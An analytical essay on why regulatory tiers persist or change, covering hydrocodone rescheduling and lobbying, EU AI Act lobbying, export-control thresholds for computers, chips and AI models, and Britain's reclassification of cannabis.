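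The provision disappeared when the two chambers negotiated the final bill. Representative Fred Upton, who chaired the House committee responsible, had blocked it after appeals from drug industry executives and other groups. He had received nearly $300,000 from the industry in the previous election cycle, more than any other House member. A spokeswoman said Upton thought the agencies should make such decisions because they had the expertise.

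Manchin got a public meeting instead. Gilbert, Palmer and Houck (2012), in *FDASIA Calls for Public Meeting on Rescheduling Hydrocodone Combination Products*, noted that the law might still affect the pills' schedule by a different route from the one Manchin had proposed, and it did. Sharon Walsh, a researcher who presented at the meeting, told Meier and Lipton that the advisers at first seemed likely to agree with FDA scientists that the evidence was too weak. Their position appeared to shift as they reviewed the data and heard from patients the pills had helped and from parents whose children had died.

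The vote didn't bind the FDA, and the lobbying continued on both sides. Drug Store News' *NCPA among industry associations rejecting proposal to reschedule hydrocodone* (March 2013) reported that community pharmacists still opposed the change. Manchin contacted senior officials at the White House, the FDA and the health department, and got other lawmakers to do the same.

The health department said it changed its recommendation partly because of rising abuse, the advisers' vote and the public comments. The DEA, which had been asking for a review since 2004, found that people abused hydrocodone pills and oxycodone products at largely similar rates.

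The DEA received 573 comments on its proposal, of which 52 percent supported it and 41 percent opposed it. Most of the pharmacists and pharmacy students opposed it, as did 32 of the 35 people who said they used the pills. But 41 of the 73 physicians supported it, although the American Medical Association had raised concerns about the change in 2012. People who write to an agency are not a random sample of their profession. Opponents could also have requested a formal hearing, which would probably have delayed the rule, but none did.

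In *Effect of US Drug Enforcement Administration's Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Analgesic Products on Opioid Analgesic Prescribing*, Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) found that pharmacies filled 22 percent fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combination pills in the year after the rescheduling, a drop of about 26 million. The end of refills accounted for roughly three-quarters of the drop. Prescriptions for other opioid painkillers rose by about 5 percent, so some doctors probably switched drugs.

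The tier change clearly affected prescribing, but we can't tell from that whether it saved lives. Lawrence and Pozen argue that the wider crackdown on prescription opioids drove people with addictions to switch to heroin and then to fentanyl, which are more dangerous.

### From "they lobbied" to "lobbying caused it"

KFF Health News' *Lobbying Sinks Efforts To Impose Restrictions On Painkillers* (2012) blamed pharmacists and drugstores for the loss of the Senate's provision. The evidence is fairly good. Nobody in the Senate had objected to the provision, it was gone within weeks, and Upton, the committee chairman who blocked it, had heard from the industry. Still, the pharmacy groups reasonably complained that the Senate had acted without much deliberation, and Upton might have objected even without the lobbying.

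Even if the amendment failed entirely because of lobbying, that explains only part of the roughly 15-year wait. The 2012 bill became law on 9 July, and the move to Schedule II took effect 27 months later. If the amendment would have moved the pills on the day the bill became law, its defeat delayed the move by those 27 months. The DEA had spent about five years on the petition before it asked for a health evaluation, and the health department took another four to answer.

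Lobbying may also have added to the delay in those years, since drugstores and patient groups had long opposed the change. But Meier and Lipton found a simpler reason why the FDA could refuse in 2008, the lack of clear data on either side. A slow agency with weak evidence could have caused most of the delay without outside pressure.

To measure lobbyists' influence over tiers, one would have to compare how often proposals fail when lobbyists oppose them with how often similar proposals fail when nobody lobbies against them. Suppose legislators reject 70 percent of proposals for stricter tiers because they dislike changing the law, and lobbyists oppose every proposal. The lobbyists would be on the winning side 70 percent of the time even if they had no influence.

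Spending is an equally poor guide to who wins. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pro-painkiller echo chamber shaped policy amid drug epidemic*, drug makers and their allies spent more than $880 million on lobbying and campaigns from 2006 to 2015, while the few groups that wanted restrictions on painkillers spent about $4 million. Companies lobby on many subjects, so these totals don't show what either side spent on hydrocodone. But the side with far less money still won in 2014.

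### Who should decide a drug's tier

Lawrence and Pozen think that drug companies have unusually strong reasons to influence regulators. Many of their products are habit-forming, so a first sale can lead to many more. Patents also leave a drug with a single seller (in Olson's terms, a group of one), and that seller keeps the whole benefit of any lobbying it pays for.

The second reason applies less to hydrocodone, because many companies were selling generic versions by then. Lawrence and Pozen accept that the concern is much weaker for drugs without patents, but they point out that competing firms can act together through a trade association. Generic drug makers and drugstores both did so in 2012.

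Lawrence and Pozen defend the schedules' effect on lobbying. Because each schedule applies the same rules to many drugs, a proposal to change those rules concerns many different groups, and no single company can easily dominate the debate. A law written for one product attracts mainly the companies that sell it, as happened with hemp. The public can also follow an argument about whether a drug belongs in Schedule I or III more easily than one about hundreds of pages of technical rules.

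This defence works better for changes to a tier's duties than for changes to which tier a product is in. The hydrocodone dispute was about one group of products, and the companies that made and sold them led the opposition.

Lawrence and Pozen would take drug scheduling away from the DEA, where Lawrence was a senior adviser in 2022 and 2023. They argue that an agency built around criminal enforcement gives too little weight to public health and has a budgetary reason to keep criminal controls. They also write that the DEA has never granted a rescheduling petition from anyone but a drug company. Hydrocodone seems to be a counterexample, because according to the DEA's rule, its move to a stricter schedule began with a doctor's petition. The claim may be true of petitions for a looser schedule.

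Their simplest remedy is for the attorney general, who has the legal power to schedule drugs, to stop delegating it to the DEA. But they would prefer to give the power to the head of a health agency who answers to the president. They oppose leaving the decision to experts insulated from politics, because they think science alone can't settle how to weigh pleasure, pain relief, addiction and the costs of punishment. They also warn that people move between jobs at the FDA and in the drug industry, which gives companies another way to influence experts.

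In *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, Gillespie and Oliva reply that moving the decision to the attorney general would keep it within law enforcement. This is a fair objection to the simplest remedy, but not to the one Lawrence and Pozen prefer. The main disagreement between the two pairs is about political control. Gillespie and Oliva think some insulation from politics is useful because long-standing prejudice against drug users affects what voters and politicians want. They also think the FDA can weigh more kinds of evidence than Lawrence and Pozen believe it can, including records of how patients fare outside clinical trials.

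Each side can cite hydrocodone. The health experts recommended the looser schedule in 2008 and changed their minds after a public meeting that a politician had forced. The enforcement agency had pressed for the stricter schedule, as Lawrence and Pozen would predict, and the health department eventually agreed with it. But political control first helped the industry, when politicians blocked the move to the stricter schedule in 2012.

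Gillespie and Oliva also say that moves to stricter schedules are far more common than moves to looser ones. But among the best-known moves since 1970, slightly more loosened controls than tightened them. Their claim is more plausible if it also counts drugs that the DEA scheduled for the first time.

### The European Union's AI Act

Companies and governments lobbied over the tiers of the EU's AI Act before anyone had classified a system under it. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring or education. This left open how to treat a general-purpose system such as GPT-3, which has many uses.

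In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper about which AI systems should count as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in *Time*, published its contents. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that could have classified systems as high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. It wanted the high-risk tier to exclude minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting job descriptions.

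The next big dispute was over foundation models, the large models that companies use to build many different products. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

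After the Act became law in 2024, the argument turned to its timetable. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. That November, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions urged the European Commission not to weaken the EU's digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendments that followed.

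| Who asked | For what | What the law says |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | They are not, but their developers have separate duties |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Minor uses in hiring and education should not be high-risk | Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Codes of conduct for foundation models, without penalties at first | Binding duties and fines, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
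| European companies, 2025 | A two-year pause | High-risk duties start 12 or 16 months later than planned |
| Civil society groups, 2025 | No weakening of existing protections | The delay went ahead, and lawmakers added a ban on AI "nudification" apps |

OpenAI's requests match the final text most closely, but a match is weak evidence of influence. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, so OpenAI's paper may have made no difference by itself. Lawmakers also had their own reason to treat general-purpose systems separately, because a tier based on use doesn't suit a system with no particular use. Perrigo's article shows that the exemption for minor tasks came after OpenAI had asked for something like it, which makes influence more plausible there.

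The three governments were far more powerful than any company, yet they got much less than they wanted. It is also hard to tell how far they were acting for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, because a government that wants a national AI industry might oppose strict rules without being asked. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which gave the Commission a reason to postpone the duties even if no one had written to ask for a delay.

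### What companies know

Lobbyists often defend their work by saying that regulators need the information, which is partly true. A pharmacist knows better than a DEA official how many bottles fit in a safe, and an AI developer knows things about its own models that no legislator could find out alone. Some of the warnings about hydrocodone were reasonable. Experts told Meier and Lipton that patients in rural areas and nursing homes would have trouble getting the pills under the new rules.

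Companies choose which information to give the government. In the 1970s, drug companies told Congress that adding acetaminophen to hydrocodone would reduce its misuse. About forty years later, Meier and Lipton found that researchers had hardly tested whether it did. The claim had helped to keep the combination pills in Schedule III, so their makers had little reason to pay for a study that might disprove it.

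Regulators can use what companies tell them more safely if someone with the opposite interest can check it. The 2013 hydrocodone meeting allowed some of this checking, since the advisers heard from patients and bereaved parents and saw a presentation from the DEA. In many disputes over tiers, no such opponent appears, for the reason Olson gave.

### Which way lobbying pushes

Lobbying can keep a tier in place or change it, depending mostly on whether the tier is stricter than the companies with the most at stake would like. The makers and sellers of hydrocodone pills defended the drug's place in Schedule III. A company with a new medicine in Schedule I has a strong incentive to pay for trials and press for a move. Satellite makers campaigned to get their products off the military export list.

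This would help explain why medical devices have moved down more often than up. It also suggests that a loose tier for a profitable product is especially likely to last, as is a strict tier for something that no company expects to profit from, such as an unpatentable plant.

But companies can lose when the harm becomes hard to ignore and someone organises the people it affects. By the time the FDA changed its position on hydrocodone, overdoses involving opioid painkillers had killed more than 100,000 Americans in a decade, according to an estimate in Meier and Lipton. Dougherty had warned about the pills 14 years before the FDA acted.

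## Fixed thresholds and moving technology: export-control lists

A hydrocodone pill sold in 2014 was much the same as one sold in 1999, so its tier went out of date only as evidence of harm built up. Export controls can go out of date because the technology itself changes. Many entries define a controlled item by a number, such as a computer's speed, and manufacturers keep improving their products until ordinary ones exceed it.

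Suppose officials require a licence to export any computer with a speed above 2,000. Ordinary computers run at 500, and their speed doubles every 18 months. They will reach the limit after

18 months × log₂(2,000 ÷ 500) = 36 months

Doubling the limit to 4,000 would add only another 18 months. A buyer may also be able to match the power of a controlled machine by linking several uncontrolled ones. The same limit can therefore restrict harmless products while leaving dangerous ones uncontrolled.

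Like the infrared sensor in the earlier example, a computer that exceeds the limit still meets the criteria, so its tier is not sticky in the strict sense. But the threshold is out of date if officials choosing it again for the same reasons would set it higher.

### Computer speed limits

Until 2006 the United States rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive limits. The limits shown below from 1996 onward are those for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The speeds of commercial machines come from three GAO audits: *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

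| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Commercial machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | By October 1999 a single Pentium III chip ran at 1,710 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same chip passed this limit too |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | By October 1999 a server with eight Pentium III chips ran at 8,983 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Intel expected an eight-chip server to run at 12,251 by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Clusters of ordinary machines had already reached about 70,000 |
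| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same clusters were two and a half times as fast |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | By May 2002 one company made a server that ran at nearly 190,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same server came close to this limit |

Presidents raised the limit seven times in about eight years, and it doubled roughly every ten months, but ordinary computers kept catching up. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

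Apple's Power Mac G4 was caught by a limit that had fallen behind. In 1999 exporters needed a licence to sell anything above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in about 50 countries, and had to give the government advance notice of sales to civilians there. The chip in Apple's new desktop ran at 2,469. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the company turned the restriction into advertising until the government raised the limit in January 2000. (For civilian buyers it was less a ban than a form to file.)

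In July 1999, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) forecast that companies would be selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS within months. But a 1997 law required the president to notify Congress and then wait six months before raising the level that triggered advance notice. The White House wanted to cut the wait to one month, and Congress later set it at 60 days.

The limits depended more on how widely computers were sold than on how dangerous they were. According to GAO, the president's 1999 report to Congress concluded that computers of any speed could be used for significant military work. Officials raised the limit because they thought the machines were too widely sold to control. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. A year later the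 limit was 19 times that. A threshold can therefore be updated often and still be a poor guide to risk.

The unit of measurement changed much more slowly than the limits. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, yet the government used it for another ten years. The Commerce Department's export-control office finally replaced it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts high-precision arithmetic in trillions of operations per second, then multiplies by 0.9 for vector processors, which the most specialised scientific computers used, and by 0.3 for others. For two machines with the same peak speed of one trillion,

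vector machine: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

ordinary machine: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

With the limit at 0.75, only the vector machine needed a licence. The old measure had rated the two kinds of machine about equally, although the vector machines mattered more for national security.

The 2006 rule also removed an obsolete threshold. Computers of 500 MTOPS or less had been exempt from a requirement to notify Congress before certain sales to countries that supported terrorism, but after the main limit rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. It kept another limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip, for sales to those countries, though the US may have intended that limit to cover nearly every computer.

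By the 2020s the main limit was 29 on the new scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 because ordinary business servers were approaching the old limit. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries that agree on common export lists, expected the new limit to last a few years. The same rule ended controls on technical data about four manufacturing processes. The entry covering them had not changed since 1996, although all four had become common in industry, including in making golf clubs and cars.

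### Satellites

Congress has the constitutional power to regulate exports but has delegated most decisions about dual-use goods to the executive (Fergusson 2005, *The Export Administration Act*). For nearly 14 years, Congress made an exception for commercial satellites.

According to Learn Export Compliance's *Satellites and Spacecraft Shift from USML to CCL*, the government moved commercial satellites from the military list to the Commerce list in 1996. A scandal followed over two American companies, Loral and Hughes, that had helped Chinese engineers work out why a rocket carrying a US satellite crashed. The main violations concerned rocket technology, but Congress passed a law that returned satellites to the military list in March 1999. The law also removed the president's power to move them.

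Ten years later Congress asked for a review of the risks. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that satellites and related items were the only dual-use goods the law required the government to treat as military. No other country with a space industry controlled all commercial satellites this way. Foreign companies sold equivalent products, and customers avoided American parts because of the restrictions. As a result, the United States learned less about other countries' space programmes.

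According to the review, a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications or to jam other satellites, but the departments thought the Commerce Department's rules could manage that risk. The departments also asked Congress to restore the president's power to decide, so they had some interest in finding that the existing law worked badly.

Congress returned the power in a law that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) then moved some electronic parts off the military list in June 2014 and many satellites that November. Satellites had been back on the list for nearly 14 years when Congress acted, and the agencies took another 22 months.

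### Encryption and intrusion software

Encryption software was on the military list in the early 1990s, when American companies wanted to sell it abroad. Officials readily approved products with 40-bit keys but resisted longer ones. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so it takes that many times as long to guess. As computers became faster, 40-bit keys gave customers less and less protection, and the threshold became outdated just as the computer limits did.

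In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list by executive order, without a new law. Controls remained, and most retail products became freely exportable only in January 2000, after a one-time review. Pressure had come from litigation as well as industry. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had sued the government, arguing that publishing source code was protected speech, and in April 1996 a federal judge ruled that code counted as speech.

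No single government could rewrite the entry on intrusion software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control tools for creating or operating programs that evade a computer's defences. They wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered tools that security researchers use. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program may need to send code that exploits it to the program's maker, which may be in another country.

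The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced that the United States would adopt the group's other 2013 changes but leave the cybersecurity entries for a separate rule. When the bureau proposed that rule in May 2015, researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that it did not go ahead. American negotiators returned to the Wassenaar group, and in December 2017 the group exempted the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyberattacks. The process took four years because every member must agree to changes to the list. But each country applies the list through its own laws, so American researchers never had to work under the original wording at home. The United States issued a rule based on the narrower version in 2021.

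### AI chips and models

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. They had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and they had to score at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's A100, the score was

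312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also met the data condition exactly. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400, kept the processing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the department dropped the data condition and added a test of performance relative to chip size, which brought the A800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. Unlike the computer makers, whose products had exceeded the old MTOPS limits as they improved, Nvidia got under the chip limits by lowering some of its products' specifications.

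Later decisions mostly kept the numerical limits and changed which sales the government would allow. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant one. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which scores more than three times the 2022 limit, if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 that let officials consider such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default.

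The first control on AI models themselves lasted four months. In January 2025 the department added an entry for the weights of some unreleased models, with a threshold based on training compute. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, under a new president, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The government controlled models again in June 2026, this time with no threshold. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models.

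The government eased the order in late June and lifted it on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The restriction lasted 18 days.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. These entries depend on a model's training data or an agent's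 purpose, so faster computers would not make them out of date.

At least one proposed entry may depend on model size. China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that two Chinese models already exceed that size. If the final list includes this threshold, it could become outdated. Ordinary models may grow past it, and developers may learn to get the same abilities from smaller ones.

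The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them from abroad through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order of June 2026 also restricted such remote access. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* calls the revision part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade. The ministries asked for public comments, and the new bans and restrictions depend on a final list.

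### When entries move quickly

These cases suggest that an export-control entry changes quickly when the executive can revise it alone and a large industry is losing money because of it.

| Entry | Who could change it | Who was losing from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main computer limit | The president, with notice to Congress from late 1997 | Large computer makers | Seven rises in about eight years |
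| Encryption | The president | Software companies | Changed lists by a single order |
| Anthropic's models | The Commerce Secretary | A leading AI company and its customers | Lifted after 18 days |
| Satellites, from 1999 | Congress | Satellite makers | Nearly 14 years until a new law |
| Intrusion software | All Wassenaar countries together | Security researchers and companies | Four years until the narrower wording |
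| 500 MTOPS exemption | The executive | Nobody | Eight years with no effect before removal |

Satellites are the best evidence that the executive's power to reclassify matters, because the executive and Congress controlled the same products at different times. The executive reclassified them in 1996, but after Congress took over the decision, the industry's complaints had no effect for more than a decade. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Loral and Hughes scandal would have made any president more cautious. The forgotten exemption suggests that this power alone is not enough, because officials could have removed the exemption at any time, but no company had a reason to remind them.

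Executive agencies had the power to reschedule hydrocodone but still took 15 years. The DEA had to wait for the health department and invite public comments, and the industry with the most at stake wanted the drug to stay in its existing tier. Export rules, by contrast, are largely exempt from the usual comment process because they involve military and foreign affairs, so the new computer formula took effect on the day it was published in 2006. The treaty route gave the acting attorney general similar freedom over marijuana in April 2026.

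Another explanation for the contrast with drugs is that export officials had more reason to change their entries, because computers became hundreds of times faster within a decade while a drug's effects on the body stay the same. The number of changes therefore exaggerates how responsive the officials were. A fairer test would measure how long each entry stayed in force after its product became widely available, and compare these delays according to who could change the entry. The sample would need to be large and include obscure entries, such as the four manufacturing processes, since the famous cases are famous partly because a large industry complained.

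### The cost of speed

The January 2002 increase in the computer export limit began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report to Congress predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, which would run at about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally. In 2001, the department had received just 16 applications to export computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and had approved all but one.

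The State Department replied that the limit was pointless anyway, because buyers could link smaller machines together. If so, the decision may have been right even though the published reason was wrong. But a Defense Department analysis had concluded three months earlier that linked machines could not match a single powerful computer. The president's report did not address the disagreement, although the law required it to assess the effect on national security.

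Rapid changes also make controls hard to plan around. A company that designs a chip to fit today's limit can't know whether officials will change the limit, or how they treat licence applications, before the chip goes on sale. The H20 went from permitted to restricted and back in about three months. Officials can also impose an order as quickly as they lift one, and Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models on the day the company announced the order.

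Less is publicly known about the government's reasons in the Anthropic case than about its reasons for computers in 2002. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. After the government lifted the restrictions, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear why officials had changed their minds.

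Such secrecy can be justified, since publicly explaining how a model could help an attacker might itself help attackers, and a months-long hearing would be too slow for an urgent threat. But officials could have had other agencies check their reasoning in private. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not undergone interagency review and did not require it.

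## Unequal blame, and when keeping a tier is right

An official who has good evidence for changing a tier, and the power to change it alone, may still have a personal reason to leave it. If the official moves a drug to a looser tier and it kills someone, reporters can name both the victim and the official. People who would have been helped by a drug left in a strict tier seldom find out.

Suppose keeping a medicine in a strict tier costs 200 lives a year because patients can't get it. Moving it to a looser tier would save those lives but cause 20 deaths a year from side effects, a net saving of 180 lives a year. Suppose also that the public blames the official who sets the tier for half of the deaths from side effects, but for only one in a hundred of the deaths from lack of treatment. The official would face blame for 10 deaths a year after moving the medicine, and for 2 after keeping it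 in the strict tier.

Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda or pass them to someone else. Civil servants have similar reasons for caution. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports Nielsen and Moynihan's finding that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results.

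### Whether the record fits

If officials mainly fear blame for tiers that are too light, they should move products to stricter tiers more often than to lighter ones, and more quickly. The first prediction is wrong for medical devices and drugs, which have both moved down more often than up. This doesn't refute the argument by itself, because pressure from companies and strict default tiers could produce that pattern even if officials were reluctant to loosen tiers.

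The prediction about speed fits the evidence better, at least for drugs. The attorney general can control a drug quickly, with less fact-finding, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Patients who suffer because a drug's schedule is too strict have no equivalent emergency procedure.

The ordinary procedure can also tighten a drug's classification quickly. According to the Federal Register (2026), the health department recommended Schedule I for five sedatives related to Valium in June 2025, and the DEA published its final rule less than nine months later. Hydrocodone pills moved to a stricter schedule eight months after the department recommended it. But most marijuana is still in Schedule I more than three years after the department recommended a less strict schedule.

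But these comparisons make the blame argument look stronger than it is. The five sedatives had no accepted medical use in the United States, so few lawful sellers had a reason to object. The hydrocodone case began with a petition 14 years before the recommendation, so measuring from the recommendation leaves out its longest part. And the FDA took 22 years to tighten the rules on metal-on-metal hips after putting them on its high-priority list, even though failed implants are the kind of visible harm that should worry an official.

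Weaver's premise fits this record better if it applies to both tightening and loosening a tier. Companies and patients complain when a stricter tier takes away something they already have, and a looser tier exposes people to a new risk. An official who does nothing avoids blame for either, at least for a while, so fear of blame explains delay in general better than it explains a preference for strict tiers.

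Officials should also find it easier to act when someone else takes responsibility. The DEA had refused four times to reschedule marijuana. After a presidential order, it told a judge in August 2026 that the drug "can no longer remain in Schedule I", according to Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Makes Final Schedule III Case*. But agencies generally follow presidential orders, so the DEA might have done the same even if nobody there had worried about blame.

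### Good reasons to leave a tier alone

An official who hesitates may be right, because early evidence about a product is often wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 items on a list are in the wrong tier, and that a study of any item gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If researchers study every item once, they will correctly identify 80 of the misplaced items but also wrongly report that 180 of the other 900 are misplaced. If officials moved all 260, more than two-thirds of the moves would be mistakes.

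Waiting for more studies makes reclassification more accurate. If officials moved only the items that two independent studies agreed were misplaced, they would be right 64 percent of the time. Requiring three studies to agree would raise that to 88 percent.

People also invest on the assumption that a tier will last. A manufacturer may spend years on a trial that only the strictest device class requires, and a laboratory may pay for secure rooms. If officials often change the rules soon afterwards, companies and universities will be slower to invest again. But this is usually a reason to give notice before changing a tier, as the FDA did with public defibrillators, rather than to keep the tier indefinitely.

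Frequent changes may also attract lobbying. If officials have just moved a product to a different tier, its supporters and opponents have reason to think officials could move it again. Both sides have less reason to keep lobbying if officials reopen a tier only when there is new evidence.

### A rule for deciding

Officials can weigh these considerations against the harm of a wrong tier in a single comparison. They should move an item when

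p × L × t > S + (1 − p) × M

Here p is the chance that the present tier is wrong, L is the yearly loss if it is, and t is the number of years the new tier will apply. S is the cost of switching, and M is the total loss if switching is a mistake. The left side is the expected loss from keeping the present tier, and the right side is the expected loss from switching.

The following numbers are invented, with money standing in for every kind of loss.

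| | Long-lived drug | Short-lived AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the present tier is wrong (p) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yearly loss if it is wrong (L) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Years the new tier will apply (t) | 20 | 0.5 |
| Switching cost (S) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Loss from a mistaken move (M) | $300 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss from staying | $600 million | $15 million |
| Expected cost of moving | $160 million | $48 million |
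| Decision | Move | Stay |

For the drug, the two sides are equal when p is about 0.26, so officials should move it if p is higher than that, even if its present tier is more likely right than wrong. Suppose they considered waiting a year for another study that would be right 80 percent of the time. If the study supported the present tier, p would fall from 0.6 to 0.27, roughly the break-even point. The study could therefore hardly improve the decision, and waiting for it would cost an expected $30 million.

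Unequal blame can reverse the result. An official who feels the full loss from a mistaken move, but only a tenth of the loss from the present tier, would weigh $60 million for keeping the tier against $160 million for moving the drug, and would leave it where it is.

For the AI model, keeping the tier is right even if officials are certain it is wrong, because correcting it would save $25 million and cost $40 million. But if the same criteria would put the model's successors in the wrong tier for ten years, changing the criteria would avoid an expected loss of $300 million. Even if M grew in proportion, to $400 million, the expected cost would be only $200 million. When companies replace products quickly, it can make sense to correct the criteria and leave the individual assignments alone.

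But a model's short life doesn't always make M small. If officials wrongly loosen the tier of a dangerous model and its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. L can also be so large that half a year matters. If L is $200 million a year, officials should change the tier of the model in the table.

In practice, officials have to guess most of these numbers. They also have to weigh pain, liberty and the risk of death against one another, and people who agree about the evidence may weigh them very differently.

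### Cannabis in Britain

Britain sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties in Class A. The Misuse of Drugs Act introduced this system in the 1970s and put most cannabis preparations in Class B. In March 2002 the government's expert advisers recommended putting all cannabis preparations in Class C. The home secretary, David Blunkett, accepted the advice, and the change took effect on 29 January 2004.

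Just over a year later, the next home secretary asked the advisers to reconsider because of new research on cannabis and mental health (Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, 2006). The advisers concluded that cannabis could worsen existing mental illness but, at worst, carried a very small risk of causing schizophrenia. They recommended keeping it in Class C, and the government agreed.

In July 2007 the government again asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) to review the classification of cannabis, citing public concern about "skunk", a stronger form of the drug. In its *Submission to the ACMD cannabis classification review*, the drug policy research group UKDPC called the request virtually identical to the earlier one. The council again recommended Class C, and wrote in *Cannabis* (2008) that criminal penalties would have only a limited effect on use, whatever the drug's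 class.

This time the government rejected the advice. In May 2008 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced that cannabis would return to Class B, which would raise the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five (Dyer, 2008, *Government tightens rules on cannabis despite recommendation not to do so*). Michael Rawlins, who chaired the council, said the change was not warranted and would not achieve its aim. Parliament approved the change, which took effect in early 2009.

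Smith had an argument for moving cannabis to Class B, since the advisers had acknowledged in 2006 that nobody knew whether people who smoked stronger cannabis took in more of its main intoxicant. A cautious minister could think that the danger to a few vulnerable young people outweighed the harm of harsher penalties for everyone else. But New Law Journal's *Cannabis crackdown* (2008) points out that, by the government's own account, cannabis use had fallen significantly in every age group. The fall makes the change look less urgent, though it doesn't show that Class C was harmless, since use might have fallen faster under Class B.

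The two reversals seem to support the worry that changing a tier invites pressure to change it again, since both requests for a review came soon after the 2004 move. But the new research and stronger cannabis might have led to the same reviews even if cannabis had stayed in Class B. Fear of blame could explain why Smith overruled the advisers, which no government had done for 30 years, but it can't easily explain why Blunkett moved cannabis to a less strict class.

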